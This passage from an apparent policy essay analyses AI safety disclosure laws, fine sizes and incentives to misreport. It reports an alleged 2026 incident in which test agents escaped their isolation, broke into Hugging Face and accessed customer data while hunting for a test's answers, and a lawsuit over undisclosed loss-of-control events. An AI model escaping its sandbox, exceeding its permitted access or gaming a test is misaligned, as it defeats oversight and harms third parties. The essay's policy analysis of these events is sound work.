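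The theory favours Nguyen's side of this argument. A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks only its reputation, and that risk is a weak deterrent when the victims aren't its customers. Audits could still produce independent evidence. A prosecutor can also compare a public promise with the company's conduct, as later events in California showed.

| Rules | What developers report | Can a report change what they may release? | Who can check it |
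|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework, summaries of risk assessments, the most serious incidents | Only through the developer's own framework | The attorney general, once something arouses suspicion |
| New York | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No approval needed | State officials; outside evaluation is optional |
| Illinois | Much the same | No approval needed | Compulsory third-party evaluators |
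| European Union | Framework, risk assessments, serious incidents | Yes, the Commission can restrict sales | The Commission, by evaluating the model |
| White House accord | Whatever the companies and their auditors agree to | No | Auditors that the companies hire |

### Fines against the gain from lying

Suppose one of these governments began basing release decisions on developers' reports but kept its current fines. In the running example, the developer of the riskier model gains $250 million by claiming to have the safer one. Assume a developer caught lying pays the maximum fine for one violation and keeps what it earned.

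| Rules | Largest fine, in millions of dollars | Chance of getting caught at which the lie stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 | None is high enough |
| California, earlier version of the bill | 10 | None is high enough |
| New York, repeated violation | 3 | None is high enough |
| European Union, developer with revenue of $5 billion | 150 | None is high enough |
| European Union, developer with revenue of $50 billion | 1,500 | 17% |

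California would have to prove 250 separate violations to cancel the gain from this one lie. The European fine is large enough to deter the larger company because it grows with turnover, and it exceeds the gain once annual turnover passes about $8.3 billion. But turnover is a crude substitute for harm. A small company can release a model as dangerous as a large company's, and it would pay a tenth as much or less for lying about it.

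This comparison overstates the weakness of California's present law. Under SB 53, no decision depends on a developer's report, so a developer doesn't gain $250 million by distorting one. It gains some privacy and avoids bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. A $1 million fine may be enough to outweigh the smaller of these benefits. But the fine would be too small if reports had consequences, as they would under most proposals for strengthening SB 53.

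### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested SB 53 within months of its taking effect. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on 26 August that models undergoing cybersecurity tests had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) sets out both companies' accounts. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

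SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report any of this. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state decided the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. That decision is understandable given the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model and theft of model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third category covers harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The fourth requires no harm, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk and occurred outside a test designed to provoke it.

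A version of the bill that didn't require actual harm might have covered the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

The narrow definition excludes escapes from a test environment. These are the most informative events because they happen often enough to count and compare, and they resemble the loss of control that the law is meant to prevent.

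California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states also pressed the company for answers about the same attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

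### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims below are allegations from his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and no court has ruled on them.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested dangerous models in secure, constantly monitored environments, while it removed safeguards from those models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and that its agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public.

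If those figures are right and count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it knew of. The theory of voluntary disclosure predicts this for a company with bad news that outsiders can't see. The subpoena produced the larger number, but the complaint still accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by handing over mostly public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to describe every incident it knew about.

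OpenAI's answer so far is its August account, in which it promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring. Johnson (2026) asked the company about the suit for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but printed no reply.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it learned of the attack from the victim, Hugging Face, days after it happened. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its models poorly finds fewer incidents and can report them later. A victim without Hugging Face's expertise might not have noticed the attack or known whom to tell.

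The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Xinhua reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted one for each customer who read a misleading assurance, the total could be far higher. A company can't know in advance how a court will count violations, so it can only roughly estimate what a false statement will cost.

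The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike a fixed fine, the amount surrendered grows with the profit from lying. But surrendering the profits only returns a company to where it would have been had it told the truth, so a lie with any chance of going undetected is still profitable on average unless the company also faces a fine.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is a complaint about third-party harm. The suit seeks court orders to end the alleged nuisance, and these could make OpenAI bear more of the cost of prevention. But neither the orders nor the penalties would make the company pay in proportion to the risk it creates.

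### The case for rules that only require disclosure

These laws may be worth having even if they can't make a developer reveal its true estimate. SB 53's defenders see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, begins with the problem that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The authors expect the results to inform later laws, and note that New York and Illinois have already copied the approach.

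The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws. It considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The economics in the earlier sections lends this some support. A regulator that doesn't yet know how to measure danger can't write a good scoring rule or inspection manual, and a bad one would reward models that merely test well.

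Published frameworks also create a record. The complaint against OpenAI compares what the company told the public with what it allegedly did. Such a comparison is easier when a company's published commitments are more specific. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish some commitments, and its ban on false statements covers them.

Whistleblowers can supply the other half of the comparison. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors every quarter. In the earlier example,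 where the researchers believed 1% and the company published 0.4%, one of those researchers could provide the proof that the files lacked. Each potential witness raises the chance that a lie is discovered, which matters more when the fine is small.

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* goes further and says SB 53 creates a duty of care that courts can apply, but the law's text doesn't support this. A developer that published every document, reported every incident and kept every promise in a weak framework would owe no penalty under SB 53, however dangerous its model. Courts may use the law's definition of catastrophic risk when they decide negligence cases, but they would be adding a duty that the legislature left out.

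The most direct criticism comes from *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, which points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on journalists, whistleblowers and a suspicious attorney general. The OpenAI case fits that description fairly well, although there the law also depended on a victim. The case suggests that such a system can work after a spectacular failure, but it gives no reason to think that the state would have heard about the other incidents if the agents had never attacked a company able to trace them.

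### Changes now on the table

Carnegie's report recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over AI research entirely. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published eight days later, goes further. It presents recommendations from a state report, under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

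These are proposals, but California has already passed two laws that prepare for them. One creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Both address the problem of evaluators who have no reason to be honest. The shutdown power revives an idea from SB 1047 that CSIS, only five months earlier, had described as having lost support. Like staged release, it would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

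A shutdown power would also work against wider incident reporting, because it would give developers a reason to hide incidents. Suppose reporting an escape carries a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost the developer $400 million. Reporting then costs the developer $40 million on average, while the fine for failing to report is at most $1 million under the present limit. If the state would discover 60% of hidden escapes and treat them the same way as reported ones, the fine for hiding one would need to be at least $27 million to make reporting worthwhile. With a $1 million fine, the state would have to discover about 98% of them. California could raise the fine or promise a milder response to escapes that developers report themselves. If it does neither, it could receive fewer reports than it does now.

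None of the proposals described here would ask developers for a forecast and later compare it with events. California could add this cheaply. The quarterly summaries could include the number of times a developer expects to lose control of an agent in the next three months, and the state could charge $1,000 times the square of the error. A company that forecast 5 losses of control and had 20 would owe $225,000. It would minimize its expected charge by reporting the average number it expected, and its releases would not depend on the forecast, so it would have little reason to misstate the number. It could still hide incidents to make a low forecast look accurate, which is one more reason to fund people who can find them.
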